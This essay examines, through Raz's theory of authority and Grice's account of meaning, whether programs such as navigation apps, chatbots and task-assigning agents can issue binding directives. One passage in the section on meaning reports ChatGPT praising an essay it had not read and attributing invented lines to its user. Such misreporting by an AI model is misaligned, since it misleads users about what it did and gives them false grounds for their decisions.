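# Can AI systems hold authority? Raz's capacity conditions and Hobbes's line between counsel and command

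## What Raz means by authority, and four machines to test

In moral and political philosophy, authority is a right to impose duties on other people by telling them what to do. Governments claim it over citizens, and parents, employers and referees claim it within narrower limits. Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a philosopher of law who taught at Oxford, developed an account of when such claims are true. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls this account the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority.

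Raz also held that some things, such as trees, cannot have authority over people, however useful it might be to follow them, because they lack capacities that authority requires. Drivers, officials and workers now take instructions and recommendations from computer programs, and it is not obvious whether these programs have those capacities. Thomas Hobbes distinguished command from counsel in *Leviathan* (1651), and his distinction bears on what a program's output could be if it is not an exercise of authority.

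### Experts and rulers, right and power

Raz's subject is practical authority, the standing to give someone a binding reason to act by telling them what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theoretical authority, by contrast, as an expert in some area of inquiry, whose word is a reason to believe something. A meteorologist who forecasts a gale gives a skipper a reason to believe that a gale is coming, but the skipper still has to work out whether to sail. A harbour master who closes the harbour gives her a reason not to sail, even if the sky looks clear to her.

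Practical authority can be legitimate, merely de facto, or both. Legitimate authority really binds its subjects, whether or not they obey. De facto authority is effective power over people by someone who claims a right to rule them, whether or not the claim is true. A junta that collects the taxes and runs the courts has de facto authority, and it may still be false that anyone has a duty to obey it. A robber with a gun has power but no authority of either kind, since he claims no right to the wallet. Raz is concerned with legitimate authority. As Kirby explains, the reason that a legitimate directive creates does not depend on the threat of punishment, although a threat may add a further reason to comply. (A directive is the instruction, order or rule by which someone exercises authority.)

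Disciplines use the term "legitimate authority" differently, which causes some confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists outside political philosophy follow the sociologist Max Weber and apply it to a state whose citizens largely accept its claim to rule, which political philosophers would call de facto authority. A survey in which employees accept a scheduling program's instructions as legitimate would therefore measure acceptance, but it would not show that the employees have a duty to follow those instructions.

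### The arbitrator and the three theses

Raz explains the structure of authority through the case of two people who agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute, say over who should pay to repair a wall between their gardens. They give the arbitrator their reasons: one neighbour's van hit the wall, an old deed makes the other responsible for its upkeep, and the repair is expensive. The arbitrator decides that one should pay 60% of the cost and the other 40%. From then on, the decision is itself a reason for each of them to pay. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to*, quotes Raz on such disputants: "They ought to do as he says because he says so."

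The arbitrator's job is to decide on the basis of the neighbours' reasons, not his own convenience. Raz calls the reasons that already apply to the subjects dependent reasons, and his dependence thesis is that directives should rest mainly on them. This is a standard for how an authority ought to work, so an arbitrator who misreads the deed may still have made a binding award. If an award bound the neighbours only when it was correct, they would have to argue the case again to find out whether it bound them. But Raz allows them to disregard the award if the arbitrator was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up.

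In Raz's own formulation, directives should be based on the subjects' reasons. Kirby puts the requirement more strongly, saying that a command must derive from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh those reasons. The two versions are nearly equivalent for a human arbitrator, since a person who bases a decision on reasons has ordinarily tried to weigh them. The difference matters more for machines, because a program's output might match the balance of someone's reasons very closely even if nothing in the program deserves to be called an attempt to weigh them.

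According to Raz's preemption thesis, an authority's directive replaces the reasons the authority has weighed rather than simply joining them. Suppose one of the neighbours weighs the arbitrator's award alongside the damage, the deed and the cost. She has then counted the damage twice, once by itself and once as part of what the arbitrator took into account. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 10 Raz, “Authority and Justification”* illustrate this with parents who tell a child not to open the door to strangers. If the child opens it and no harm results, the parents may think he did right in one way and wrong in another, because they wanted their instruction to replace his own judgment about each stranger.

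In Raz's terms, the child has an ordinary reason to keep the door shut and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain considerations against keeping it shut. Kirby treats the combination as Raz's analysis of duty, and it explains why a duty does not feel like just another reason to be weighed against the rest. But the exclusion covers only the reasons on which the directive depends. If a neighbour needs the money for urgent surgery, the arbitrator never ruled on that need, and it may still outweigh the award.

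Raz's normal justification thesis holds that an authority is normally justified in holding this position when its subjects conform better to their reasons by following it than by judging for themselves. Himma explains "normal", which does not mean "frequent" here, through Raz's comparison with advice. The normal reason for taking advice is that it is likely to be sound, though someone might take a friend's advice to spare her feelings. Similarly, people may accept an authority to express their membership of a group, but Raz regards this as a secondary ground that cannot usually stand alone. Kirby reads Raz as giving consent a similarly small role, so even the neighbours' agreement to go to arbitration would not generally make up for an arbitrator whose awards served them badly.

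Raz called the whole account the service conception because it bases an authority's position on how it helps people act on reasons they already have. The theses support one another, and a simple calculation shows how the normal justification thesis leads to preemption. Suppose that over a long run of yes-or-no decisions the authority is right 90% of the time and the subject 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 34 of every 100 cases, with the authority right in 27 of these and the subject in 7. If the subject always follows the authority, she gets 90 right. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, without knowing which ones she has right, she gets 80. The more often she follows her own view in this way, the more of the authority's benefit she loses.

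The argument depends heavily on the words "with no sign". Himma objects that people can often tell when an authority is mistaken. A patient whose doctor advises more fruit and vegetables can give the advice great weight, keep her own judgment, and be no less healthy. If so, Himma argues, she has no prudential reason (no reason of self-interest) to treat the doctor's word as preemptive, even though the doctor is more reliable than she is. He accepts that matters change when the patient is not competent to second-guess the doctor, and he says that how often people are in that position is an empirical question. The objection limits Raz's argument, because greater reliability alone does not show that someone should stop weighing the reasons. She must also be unable to pick out the authority's mistakes well enough to gain by overruling it. A driver who can see that a bridge is closed is better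 placed to spot a mistake than an official who reads a number computed from records she has never seen.

Alongside the theses, Kirby lists an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where it is better to conform to one's reasons than to decide for oneself. Choosing a spouse or a career may fail this test even when somebody else would choose better. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes call the obligation that results from Raz's account "checkerboard in nature", since it can vary from law to law and from person to person. If a navigation app could have authority at all, it might have it over a visitor but not over a taxi driver who has worked the same streets for twenty years.

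The same notes raise a doubt about whether Raz has separated practical from theoretical authority. If governments bind people because they judge people's reasons better than the people themselves do, governing starts to look like giving advice. Part of the reply is that governments also coordinate people. Before any rule exists, drivers have reason to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, but no reason to prefer the left to the right. A directive to keep left creates a reason to prefer the left, provided that enough drivers follow it. An expert's opinion does this only if people start to treat it as a rule.

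### Not justified, or not the right kind of thing

A candidate for authority can lack it for two reasons. Following it may not be justified, perhaps because the arbitrator is biased, the doctor is out of date, or people should decide the matter for themselves. Or it may not be the kind of thing that can have authority, whatever the benefits of following it. Raz's capacity conditions concern the second reason. They are the non-moral conditions that something must meet to have authority at all, and the question here is whether machines can meet them.

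Evidence about whether following a machine is justified may not help settle whether the machine has the capacity for authority, and vice versa. A trial showing that officials make fewer mistakes when they follow a program supports the claim that following it is justified. But if Raz is right that usefulness cannot make up for a missing capacity, the trial does not show that the program has that capacity. Meeting the capacity conditions would not give a machine authority over anyone either, since many people can issue directives without having the right to.

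Cyr, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, makes both kinds of complaint about algorithmic tools that support officials' decisions. Programmers may code the wrong rules, the data may be biased or have gaps, and a correlation in the data may be spurious. These are failures to track the reasons that apply to people, and better engineering could in principle reduce them. Cyr also argues that, for certain decisions, being correct matters less than being made by a responsible moral agent or being "our decisions", and that this limits who or what can be a legitimate authority over them. Greater accuracy would not answer that complaint, but Cyr confines it to decisions to which people attach a particular meaning. Raz's capacity conditions apply to any directive, even one about which lane to use.

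One of Raz's later requirements is harder to classify. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority and what the directives are. Kirby finds other passages in Raz that point the opposite way and argues that Raz has to choose between them. If the requirement stands, a program could be far more reliable than its users and still lack authority because none of them could find out that it was. This obstacle is separate from the program's accuracy, and it need not be a permanent result of the kind of thing the program is, since an independent audit might remove it.

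### Four machines

The capacity conditions are easier to test on particular systems than on "AI" in general. The following four systems differ in what they present to people and how they produce it.

A caseworker in a child-welfare office has to decide whether to investigate a report, and her screen shows a risk score from 1 to 10. To produce such scores, developers fitted a statistical model to past cases whose outcomes they knew. The model gives a weight to each recorded fact, such as the number of earlier reports. For a new case, the program combines the weighted facts, turns the total into an estimated probability of harm and converts that to the ten-point scale. The program gives no instruction, though the office may have its own rule about what to do at 8 or above.

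A navigation app plays the words "turn left" to a driver. The app's map is a network of junctions and road segments, each with an estimated travel time, and a search algorithm finds the route with the lowest total time. When the car's satellite position comes within a set distance of a turn on that route, the app plays the matching phrase. If the driver goes straight instead, the app runs the search again from the new position.

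The third machine is a language-model assistant. A user tells it that her brother wants a loan he may not repay, and asks what she should do. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and then usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Given the conversation so far, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, selects one, adds it, and repeats until the reply is complete. The further training typically raises the probability of replies that human raters or automated graders scored highly. The model produces "You should talk to him first" by the same procedure it uses to produce a recipe or a translation.

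The last machine is an AI agent that assigns tasks to human workers. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools, messages or money. In this example, a firm wants photographs of forty shops by Friday and gives the agent a budget and a list of freelancers. The model generates text as the assistant does, but a surrounding program treats some of that text as instructions to software, such as to send a freelancer the message "Photograph the shop at 12 Mill Road by noon" or to release a payment. The program then adds the freelancer's reply to the model's input, and the model generates the next step, so the freelancer may never communicate with anyone at the firm.

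## Raz's argument that some things cannot have authority

Raz set out his capacity conditions in "Authority, Law, and Morality" (*The Monist*, 1985). The paper defends the sources thesis, on which people can find out what the law is from social facts, such as what a parliament enacted or a court decided, without moral argument. Ronald Dworkin held that law also includes the moral principles that best justify those enactments and decisions. Raz replied that law could not have authority if Dworkin were right. To show this, he had to explain what anything must be like to have authority, and his explanation can be applied to machines as well as to parliaments.

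### From a claim to a capacity

Raz begins with what legal officials say and do. Bix (2023) quotes his evidence: legal institutions are officially called "authorities", they regard themselves as having the right to impose obligations, and they hold that their subjects owe them allegiance and ought to obey. Their claim to authority may be false, as it is under a tyranny. Raz thought that we can still learn something about law from the claim, because there are some things for which nobody could sincerely claim authority.

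Martin (2023), in *Raz's appeal to law's authority*, breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Every legal system has de facto authority.
2. A system has de facto authority only if people sincerely claim or believe that it has legitimate authority.
3. People can sincerely claim or believe this only of something that is capable of having authority.
4. Anything capable of having authority must have certain features.
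5. So every legal system has those features.

Raz supports the third step by imagining a country whose law consists of propositions about the behaviour of volcanoes, such as when lava flows and how ash spreads. None of these propositions is a rule that anyone could obey or break, and it would make no sense to say that they settle what people ought to do. By contrast, the claim that an unjust tax code binds taxpayers makes sense even if it is false.

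Raz also holds that something that cannot communicate with people, such as a tree, cannot have authority over them. He calls the ability to communicate a non-normative condition, to distinguish it from the normative conditions, which concern justification.

Somebody could still say that a tree has authority. Smith (2012), in *Must the Law Be Capable of Possessing Authority?*, finds three explanations in Raz for such a remark: the speaker is insincere, misunderstands authority, or misunderstands trees. Raz argues that when legal officials say that law has authority, they cannot all be insincere. Nor can they be systematically confused about authority, because legal institutions are so central to our structures of authority that their claims help to shape the concept. Smith points out that this does not rule out the third explanation, since officials might understand authority but be wrong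 about law.

Raz's volcano and tree examples raise different questions about machines. A risk score of 8 on the caseworker's screen resembles a proposition about volcanoes, and any duty to investigate at 8 would come from the office's rule. The navigation app's "turn left" at least has the form of an instruction, so the doubt about the app is closer to the doubt about trees, namely whether it has the abilities that authority requires.

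That depends partly on what "capable" means, which Martin complains Raz never made clear. Martin takes the relevant sense to be conceptual possibility, on which something is possible unless the concepts involved rule it out. This fits the volcanoes well but the trees badly, since a fairy tale with a talking tree contains no contradiction. Real trees lack authority because of what they are like. Machines are more like the trees in this respect. The concept of a computer program does not settle whether programs can communicate or hold views, so each system has to be judged on how it works.

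Raz also required only the non-moral features needed for authority, so a machine would not fail his capacity conditions merely because it was incapable of being good. Martin finds this restriction somewhat arbitrary, because it would let a being that is evil by nature, and knows it, sincerely claim legitimate authority.

### Why a directive must be someone's view

Besides communication, Raz names two features that a directive must have. One is the view condition, which requires the directive to be, or be presented as, someone's view of how its subjects ought to act. Smith traces this condition to the dependence thesis. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in a 2013 post on Raz's paper, derives it from the idea that an authority mediates between people and their reasons, which can't happen unless someone has judged what those reasons require.

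The dependence thesis's standard for directives makes sense only for something that can rest on reasons. A landslide that blocks the road to a weak bridge may save lives, but it would be odd to praise it for taking account of the drivers' safety. For a directive to rest on reasons, someone has to consider what those reasons support. That person's conclusion is a view of how the subjects ought to act, and the directive states that view.

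This explains the first half of the condition better than the second. Suppose a minister closes a street market to help his brother's shop and announces the closure as a health measure. The order does not reflect his real view of what the traders ought to do, but Raz's wording still covers it because the minister presents it as such a view. There is good reason to want this result, because otherwise traders would have to find out the minister's private motives before they knew whether there was a directive to consider. But the order was not based on the traders' reasons, and announcing it as a health measure did not change that. The dependence thesis therefore cannot support the second half in the way it supports the first. At most, it supports the weaker requirement that people must be able to assess the directive as a judgment about their reasons.

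Machines also raise a problem for the first half of the argument. When an accident slows traffic, the navigation app gives a different instruction, which suits the driver's reasons although perhaps nobody has considered them on this occasion. If that is enough for a directive to be based on reasons, the dependence thesis does not imply the view condition. If it isn't enough, Raz needs to explain what basing a directive on reasons involves beyond reliably matching them. He does not explain this in the 1985 argument, and he had little need to, since legislators and judges are people who can consider reasons.

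Raz's dispute with Dworkin shows that he did not think a directive could have authority just by being correct, without being someone's view. On Dworkin's theory, the best moral justification of a country's statutes is part of the law even if nobody has ever thought of it. Raz objected that such law would not express anyone's judgment, and that nobody would have presented it as doing so. His objection would apply even if following the justification led people to act exactly as they should, which is also the best anyone could hope for from a machine's output.

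An authority's view does not include everything that follows from what it has decided. Raz illustrates this with a comparison from mathematics, which Philosophical Disquisitions quotes. Andrew proves that Goldbach's hypothesis (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) is true if and only if a certain equation has a positive solution. Nobody can solve the equation until another mathematician does fifty years later. The two results together establish the hypothesis, but Raz says that we would not credit Andrew with proving it.

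Raz's argument makes it harder to treat a machine's outputs as the views of the people who built it. The engineers behind a navigation app may well think that drivers should generally take the fastest route. Together with the map and this morning's traffic, that opinion may entail that a particular driver should turn left at the next junction. By Raz's reasoning, it doesn't follow that the engineers have judged that she should turn left.

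*On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (2010), a note by the legal philosopher Brian Leiter on the blog Leiter Reports, discusses a similar gap within law. Leiter was answering a question from a student, Lisa Christensen Gee, about H. L. A. Hart's theory that each legal system has a rule of recognition, a practice among officials that settles what counts as law. Hart allowed that this rule might include moral tests, so that a norm could be law because it is just. Gee observed that such a rule does express someone's view, since the officials who follow it think they should apply the moral tests.

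Leiter accepts this for the rule of recognition but denies that it helps with the norms the rule picks out. A norm might pass the moral test, and so be valid law, without expressing anyone's view of what ought to be done. The same could be true at the child-welfare office. Its managers may have decided that caseworkers should investigate every case that scores 8 or more. That is the managers' view, but it doesn't follow that anyone thinks this family needs investigating. However, Leiter leaves the words "or be presented as" out of Raz's condition, and a letter to the family that refers to "our assessment" might meet the full condition.

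### Why people must be able to tell what the directive is

The other feature is the identification condition. People must be able to tell what the directive is without reweighing the reasons it was meant to settle. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of two farmers who jointly own land and cannot agree on a fair way to divide it. They go to an arbitrator, who tells them to divide it in a fair and equitable manner. They already knew that, and to obey him they would have to resume arguing about what is fair. If he had told them to divide the land exactly midway between the boundary fences, they could have done so without settling what fairness requires.

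Smith notes that this condition follows from either the normal justification thesis or the preemption thesis. A directive cannot replace people's reasons in their thinking if they must consult those reasons to find out what it is. It also cannot help them act better. If a highly reliable authority told them only to do whatever was right, they would have to work that out for themselves, and they would not be right any more often than before.

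In one passage, Raz asks only that people be able to tell that the authority issued the directive. Smith argues that, as Raz says elsewhere, they must also be able to tell what the directive requires, because a farmer who knew only that the arbitrator had ruled would still not know what to do.

How much this excludes is disputed. Smith reports a reply from the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and Wil Waluchow, who say that the moral considerations needed to identify a directive may differ from those it was meant to settle. Suppose the neighbours with the damaged wall receive a ruling that one of them must pay "a reasonable price" for the repair. They must judge what price is reasonable, but the ruling has settled who should pay, and it seems too strict to say that it has no authority on that question. Philosophical Disquisitions raises a similar difficulty about constitutional bans on "cruel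 and unusual" punishment. Judges must rely at least partly on moral reasons to apply such a ban, yet it would be strange to conclude that the ban is not law.

Machines can often meet this condition easily. A driver who hears "turn left" doesn't need to compare the travel times on two roads to know what to do, and a freelancer can read which shop to photograph and by when. Neither has to understand how the program works to identify the instruction, although a program's opacity may make its reliability harder to check.

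The language-model assistant meets the condition less consistently. "You should talk to him first" meets it, but "do whatever is fair to you both" fails in the same way as the useless arbitrator. The assistant may also give different replies to the same question. A user who asks twice about her brother's loan may read first that she should refuse and then that she should lend half. If nothing marks one reply as final, she can choose between them only by weighing her own reasons. An arbitrator who issued two awards would leave the neighbours with the same problem, although arbitration usually has rules about which award stands.

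### An argument from weaker premises

The argument so far relies on the service conception, which many philosophers reject, so Raz offered a second argument for much the same conditions. As Philosophical Disquisitions summarises it, he assumes only that authorities should act for reasons and that what they do should make some difference to their subjects' reasons. An authority that acts for reasons bases its directive on a judgment, and for that directive to make a difference, people must be able to tell it apart from the reasons they already had.

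This argument has the advantage of not assuming that an authority serves its subjects. Someone who thinks that governments exist to glorify God, or to make the nation powerful, can still accept that governments should act for reasons. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion about an authority's views. An official may have a reason for issuing an order, such as wanting to appear decisive before an election, without having any opinion about whether people ought to obey it. Acting for reasons shows only that she has a view about her own conduct. To conclude that she has a view about her subjects' conduct, Raz needs something like the dependence thesis again, or the fact that the official presents the order as telling people what they ought to do.

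The fallback argument also faces a difficulty that arises only with machines. Its premise that authorities should act for reasons is close to trivial when applied to governments. Applied to a navigation app, it assumes that only something that can act for reasons can be an authority. A defender of machine authority might deny this and say that it is enough for the app's instructions to match the driver's reasons. The argument would then give her no independent ground for changing her mind.

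Objections to the normal justification thesis need not defeat the view condition. Himma, who used the example of the patient and her doctor against that thesis, observes that the service conception does not imply the thesis, although the two fit well together. Someone could therefore deny that better conformity to reasons ever justifies authority and still think that an authority's job is to judge what people's reasons require.

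### What Raz did not say

Raz did not say that an authority must be human, conscious, or morally responsible. *The Nature of Authority*, a work in the philosophy of law, by contrast holds that authoritative tellings come from personal and rationally competent beings. Raz's word "someone" may suggest a person, but his condition must also cover parliaments and courts. Philosophical Disquisitions reads the condition as allowing a collective body's view, even when that view doesn't reduce to the members' views. If a committee can be "someone", the word alone doesn't exclude a machine, and the question is then what a thing must be like to have a view.

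The second half of the view condition also leaves open who must present the directive as a view, to whom, and whether the view must be attributed to a real person. These details matter little for a statute, but they matter more when a firm writes "we recommend" above text that no employee has read. Custom raises related problems because nobody issues it.

Raz does not claim that his list of conditions is complete. He mentions the inability to communicate as an example of a non-normative failure, and he derives the other two conditions because he needs them for his argument about law. A machine that met all three might still lack some other capacity required for authority that he did not need to discuss.

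The view and identification conditions apply to whatever has authority, whether or not it claims to, because their derivations start from what directives are supposed to do for people and don't assume that anyone claims authority. Raz denied that every legitimate authority claims authority, but both Leiter and Philosophical Disquisitions describe the two conditions as conditions for *claiming* it. If they were only that, Raz's argument would not reach a machine that made no such claim, such as an app whose terms of use say that drivers remain responsible for their own decisions.

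### Expressing an intention to impose a duty

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz says that authorities create duties by expressing an intention to create them. He does not list the ability to do this among the capacity conditions, and none of the three theses mentions intention. But it may be a further capacity, because such an intention helps distinguish a directive from an opinion, and the other conditions leave it out.

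Suppose the harbour master remarks over lunch that nobody ought to sail this afternoon. She has communicated her view of how the skippers should act, and her listeners can tell what it is without studying the weather. She also has the legal power to close the harbour. But she has not closed it, and a skipper at the next table who sails ignores her opinion without breaching any duty to obey. On Raz's 2006 description, her remark lacks an expressed intention to impose a duty. She expresses that intention when she returns to her office and signs the notice closing the harbour.

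The argument depends heavily on whether the intention must be real. A man who promises to repay a loan while secretly planning to leave the country expresses an intention he does not have, but he has still promised. Similarly, if the harbour master signed a closure notice in a pile of papers without reading it, most people would say that the harbour was closed. So expressing an intention to impose a duty does not always require having that particular intention at the time.

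It may still require being able to have intentions. When a parrot says "I promise", nobody thinks it has promised insincerely, because a parrot cannot make promises. The harbour master, by contrast, intends her signature on the notice to have its usual effect, whatever is on the page.

The message telling a freelancer to photograph a shop by noon could fit either model. If the firm's managers set up the agent so that its messages would bind freelancers, the message may express the managers' general intention, much as the unread notice expresses the harbour master's. The freelancer's duty would then come from the firm, which would be using the agent to give instructions. If the authority is meant to be the agent's own, the managers' intention does not establish it, and someone would have to show that the agent can intend to create a duty.

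So the 2006 remark probably adds a requirement, though the case for it differs from the case for the others. The view condition comes from the idea that authority should track people's reasons, while the requirement of an expressed intention comes from the idea that authorities can choose when to bind people and when merely to give an opinion. A philosopher who cared only about tracking reasons would have little ground for requiring an expressed intention.

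### Objections to the argument about law

In *Justice in Robes* (2006), which reprints a review he published in 2002, Dworkin objects to the second of the five steps. He argues that law cannot literally claim anything. Officials can, but they need not all believe that the law they apply has moral authority, and some have been sceptical about the idea. Martin lists this among the standard objections to Raz, alongside attacks on the service conception itself. If Dworkin is right, Raz cannot use officials' claims to show what law must be like. But Raz did not derive the conditions on having authority from those claims, so the objection would not affect them.

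Smith and Martin focus on the third step, the inference from sincerely claiming authority to being capable of having it. Smith, according to the abstract, accepts that law necessarily claims authority and that Raz's account of authority is correct, but denies that law must therefore be capable of satisfying the account. Martin also does not challenge the service conception. He objects that people apply concepts by their own criteria, which may be incomplete or wrong. Someone who thinks any small invertebrate is an insect will sincerely call a spider an insect, but that does not make spiders capable of being insects.

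Martin's other examples have the same structure. Suppose a country awards the title of Great Sportsperson by public vote, and Lionel Messi holds it. A historian then shows convincingly that a great sportsperson, properly understood, must be at least 5 feet 9 inches tall. Nobody would infer from the voters' sincerity that Messi could be that tall. Another example, closer to Raz's subject, is the Bible, which many Christians regard as a legitimate authority. To follow the commandment against stealing, they have to reason morally about what counts as stealing. Martin concludes that, if Raz is right about authority, the Bible clearly cannot meet his conditions, however sincere the believers are. This example is less clear-cut than Martin suggests, since a reader may need some moral judgment to decide borderline cases of stealing but none to know that she must not take her neighbour's ox. Martin's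 general objection doesn't depend on the example, however.

Martin argues that legal officials are not an exception just because they know their trade well, since a person can speak excellent German without being able to state the rules of German grammar. Smith is more generous to Raz. He distinguishes the criteria people consciously accept for a concept from those they use in practice. For example, people may define a bachelor as an unmarried man and still hesitate to call the Pope one. Officials might similarly use Raz's theses in practice without being able to state them. But Smith doubts that we can assume this of officials everywhere. He imagines a society in which about half the people treat the directives of a recognised authority as replacing their own reasons, while the other half do not. An official there could sincerely claim authority without relying on any shared understanding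 that includes this preemption of reasons.

​ 

These objections succeed against the third step, but the question about machines does not depend on it. Raz needed that step because he wanted to reason from the claims of officials to the features of law. The argument against a machine instead starts from the conditions that anything with authority must meet, and concludes that a given machine has no authority because it does not meet them.

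Martin considers a second way of rescuing Raz, which holds that law is necessarily an authority and so must have whatever features authorities need. He replies that such reasoning can always be reversed, so that if something lacks a feature authorities need, it is not an authority. Chemists once announced the discovery of an element called monium. An element consists only of atoms with the same number of protons, and monium did not, so the right conclusion was that monium had never been an element. Applying Raz's conditions to a navigation app uses the same valid reasoning, but it remains open whether the conditions are correct and whether the app fails them.

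Smith and Martin's arguments also count against defending machine authority by treating sincere belief in a thing's authority as proof that it can have authority. If such belief were proof, a few thousand drivers who sincerely believed they had a duty to obey their navigation apps would prove that the apps had the necessary capacities. On Martin's account, their belief would show only that the apps met the drivers' own criteria.

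Smith quotes Raz, who wondered in 2006 whether there is a single concept of authority: "Are there not several concepts, all of them descending from the very same ancestors?" Raz thought this quite possible. If so, the conditions derived from his three theses apply to the concept those theses describe, and a society might have another concept under which a machine could count as an authority. Its members would still have to explain where any duty to follow the machine's output comes from. If there is no such duty, they are using the word "authority" for something other than what Raz was trying to explain.

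## Whether a machine's output communicates a directive

A forester can tell from the rings of a felled oak how old it was and which summers were dry. So if Raz is right that trees cannot communicate, communicating must involve more than providing information.

### Information and meaning

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, distinguished two kinds of meaning in his paper "Meaning" (1957). A doctor who says that a patient's spots mean measles must withdraw the remark if the patient turns out not to have measles. Grice called this natural meaning, and an oak's growth rings have it too. By contrast, three rings of a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted and seats remain.

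Grice traced this other kind of meaning to speakers' intentions. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) explains that, on his account, a speaker who asserts something intends to produce a belief in a hearer, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for forming the belief. A speaker who gives an instruction intends to produce an action instead. Grice compared a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who stops it by waving. The driver brakes for the first to avoid hitting him, but she brakes for the second because she sees that he wants her to stop, and he intended that to be her reason.

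Raz's example of the tree fits both a demanding and a weak reading of "communicate". On the demanding reading, something communicates a directive only if it intends people to act partly because they recognise that intention. On the weak reading, it need only present people with words or signs conventionally used to tell people to do something, through a process that depends on those conventions. The requirement that the process depend on conventions rules out accidents. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt an example from Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that looks like an English sentence. A walker who found a trail that looked like "go back" would not have received an instruction from the ant or anyone else.

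Directives must be communicated because they can guide people only if they reach them in a form they understand. This favours the weak reading, since a directive can reach people in such a form whatever the intentions behind it. The demanding reading also gives odd results when people issue instructions by mistake. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a doctor who means to text their child about a school test but sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor never intended the nurse to do anything. The harbour master's unread closure notice is a similar case.

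A defender of the demanding reading can reply that the doctor and the harbour master are at least able to have such intentions, unlike the parrot that says "I promise". But requiring only this ability depends on the idea that an authority must be able to choose when to bind people, not on its need to communicate with them.

### Whether the words have a meaning

Even the weak reading assumes that the output means something, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny of language models. In their example, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, and her intentions determine whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" could be about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. They argue that language models lack the intentions needed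 to determine what words mean, so the models' outputs have no meaning, and readers supply one by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

This argument is a bigger problem for the language-model assistant than for the much simpler navigation app. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because copying preserves what the author meant. The app similarly plays a phrase that somebody chose for its meaning. Its developers have never met the driver, but Stone and Stojnić note that a bank's form letter can address customers as "you" even though its designers never met them. They argue that no designer of a chatbot has decided what a particular reply should convey or in which words, so the designers' intentions cannot explain what the reply means.

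Stone and Stojnić nevertheless think that chatbot output is meaningful. They hold that the conventions of a language can give a sentence a meaning its speaker did not have in mind, as the message to the nurse illustrates. They add that critics of chatbots rely on such meanings. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced praise for an essay whose text it had not retrieved, and later attributed to her lines she had not written. Anyone who calls those claims false is taking the words in their ordinary sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that such critics are judging a meaning they have supplied themselves, though this is a rather complicated account of a simple complaint. But Stone and Stojnić do not claim that the chatbot itself means anything, so their view supports machine communication only on the weak reading.

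The dispute usually makes little difference to someone who wants to know what an instruction requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers should interpret a model's output in whatever way is likely to give them the most knowledge. A similar policy for instructions could conflict with the identification condition. Suppose a user has both a job offer and a loan offer from the same bank, and the assistant replies, "Turn down the bank's offer." She could ask a human adviser which offer he meant. If the assistant meant neither, and she chooses the interpretation that makes the reply better advice, she has weighed her reasons to identify the instruction. Usually, though, her question shows which offer the reply concerns. If she asked about the job, she can tell that the reply is about the job without deciding whether to take it.

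### Whether machines perform speech acts

A sentence can have meaning without being an order. An actor who shouts "Leave the building!" on stage has not ordered the audience out. Ordering, promising and asserting are speech acts, things people do by speaking. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, complains that disputes about language models run together questions about meaning and questions about agency. A theory that gives the models' sentences a meaning does not settle whether the models perform any speech acts. Most of the philosophical work on this question concerns assertion.

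Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current language models cannot assert. On their account, a system can assert only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe things and those it deals with can sanction it. Models with further training for correctness may meet the first requirement, but they fail the second. Williams and Bayne explain that a speaker is open to sanction in this sense only if people track its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report errors. Pressing the button changes the readings but does not harm the thermometer, because it has no interests. They see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests either.

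Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Williams and Bayne cite Gubelmann (2024) for the objection that chatbots lack intentions and the claim that they lack interests of their own. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot perform speech acts because they cannot understand other minds. It holds that understanding other minds means understanding what causes what in them, and it relies on the sweeping claim that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.

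*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within the game. This may explain why the conversation feels real, but it doesn't support machine authority, because when a child pretending to be a police officer "arrests" her uncle, he has no duty to stay put.

Williams and Bayne take a position in between. They observe that chatbots switch between what look like statements, questions, recommendations and warnings, and often produce a defence or a retraction when a user challenges them. They compare this with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may not yet understand enough to make an assertion, but she is doing more than making a noise. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion. They think chatbots, which may partially understand some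 things and have states somewhat like beliefs, are capable of it too.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree. Williams and Bayne have a good case that abilities come in degrees, since children acquire the ability to speak by stages. It is harder to see how directives could come in degrees. A freelancer who receives the message "Photograph the shop at 12 Mill Road by noon" either has a new duty or does not, and the AI agent's being only partly able to give instructions does not settle which.

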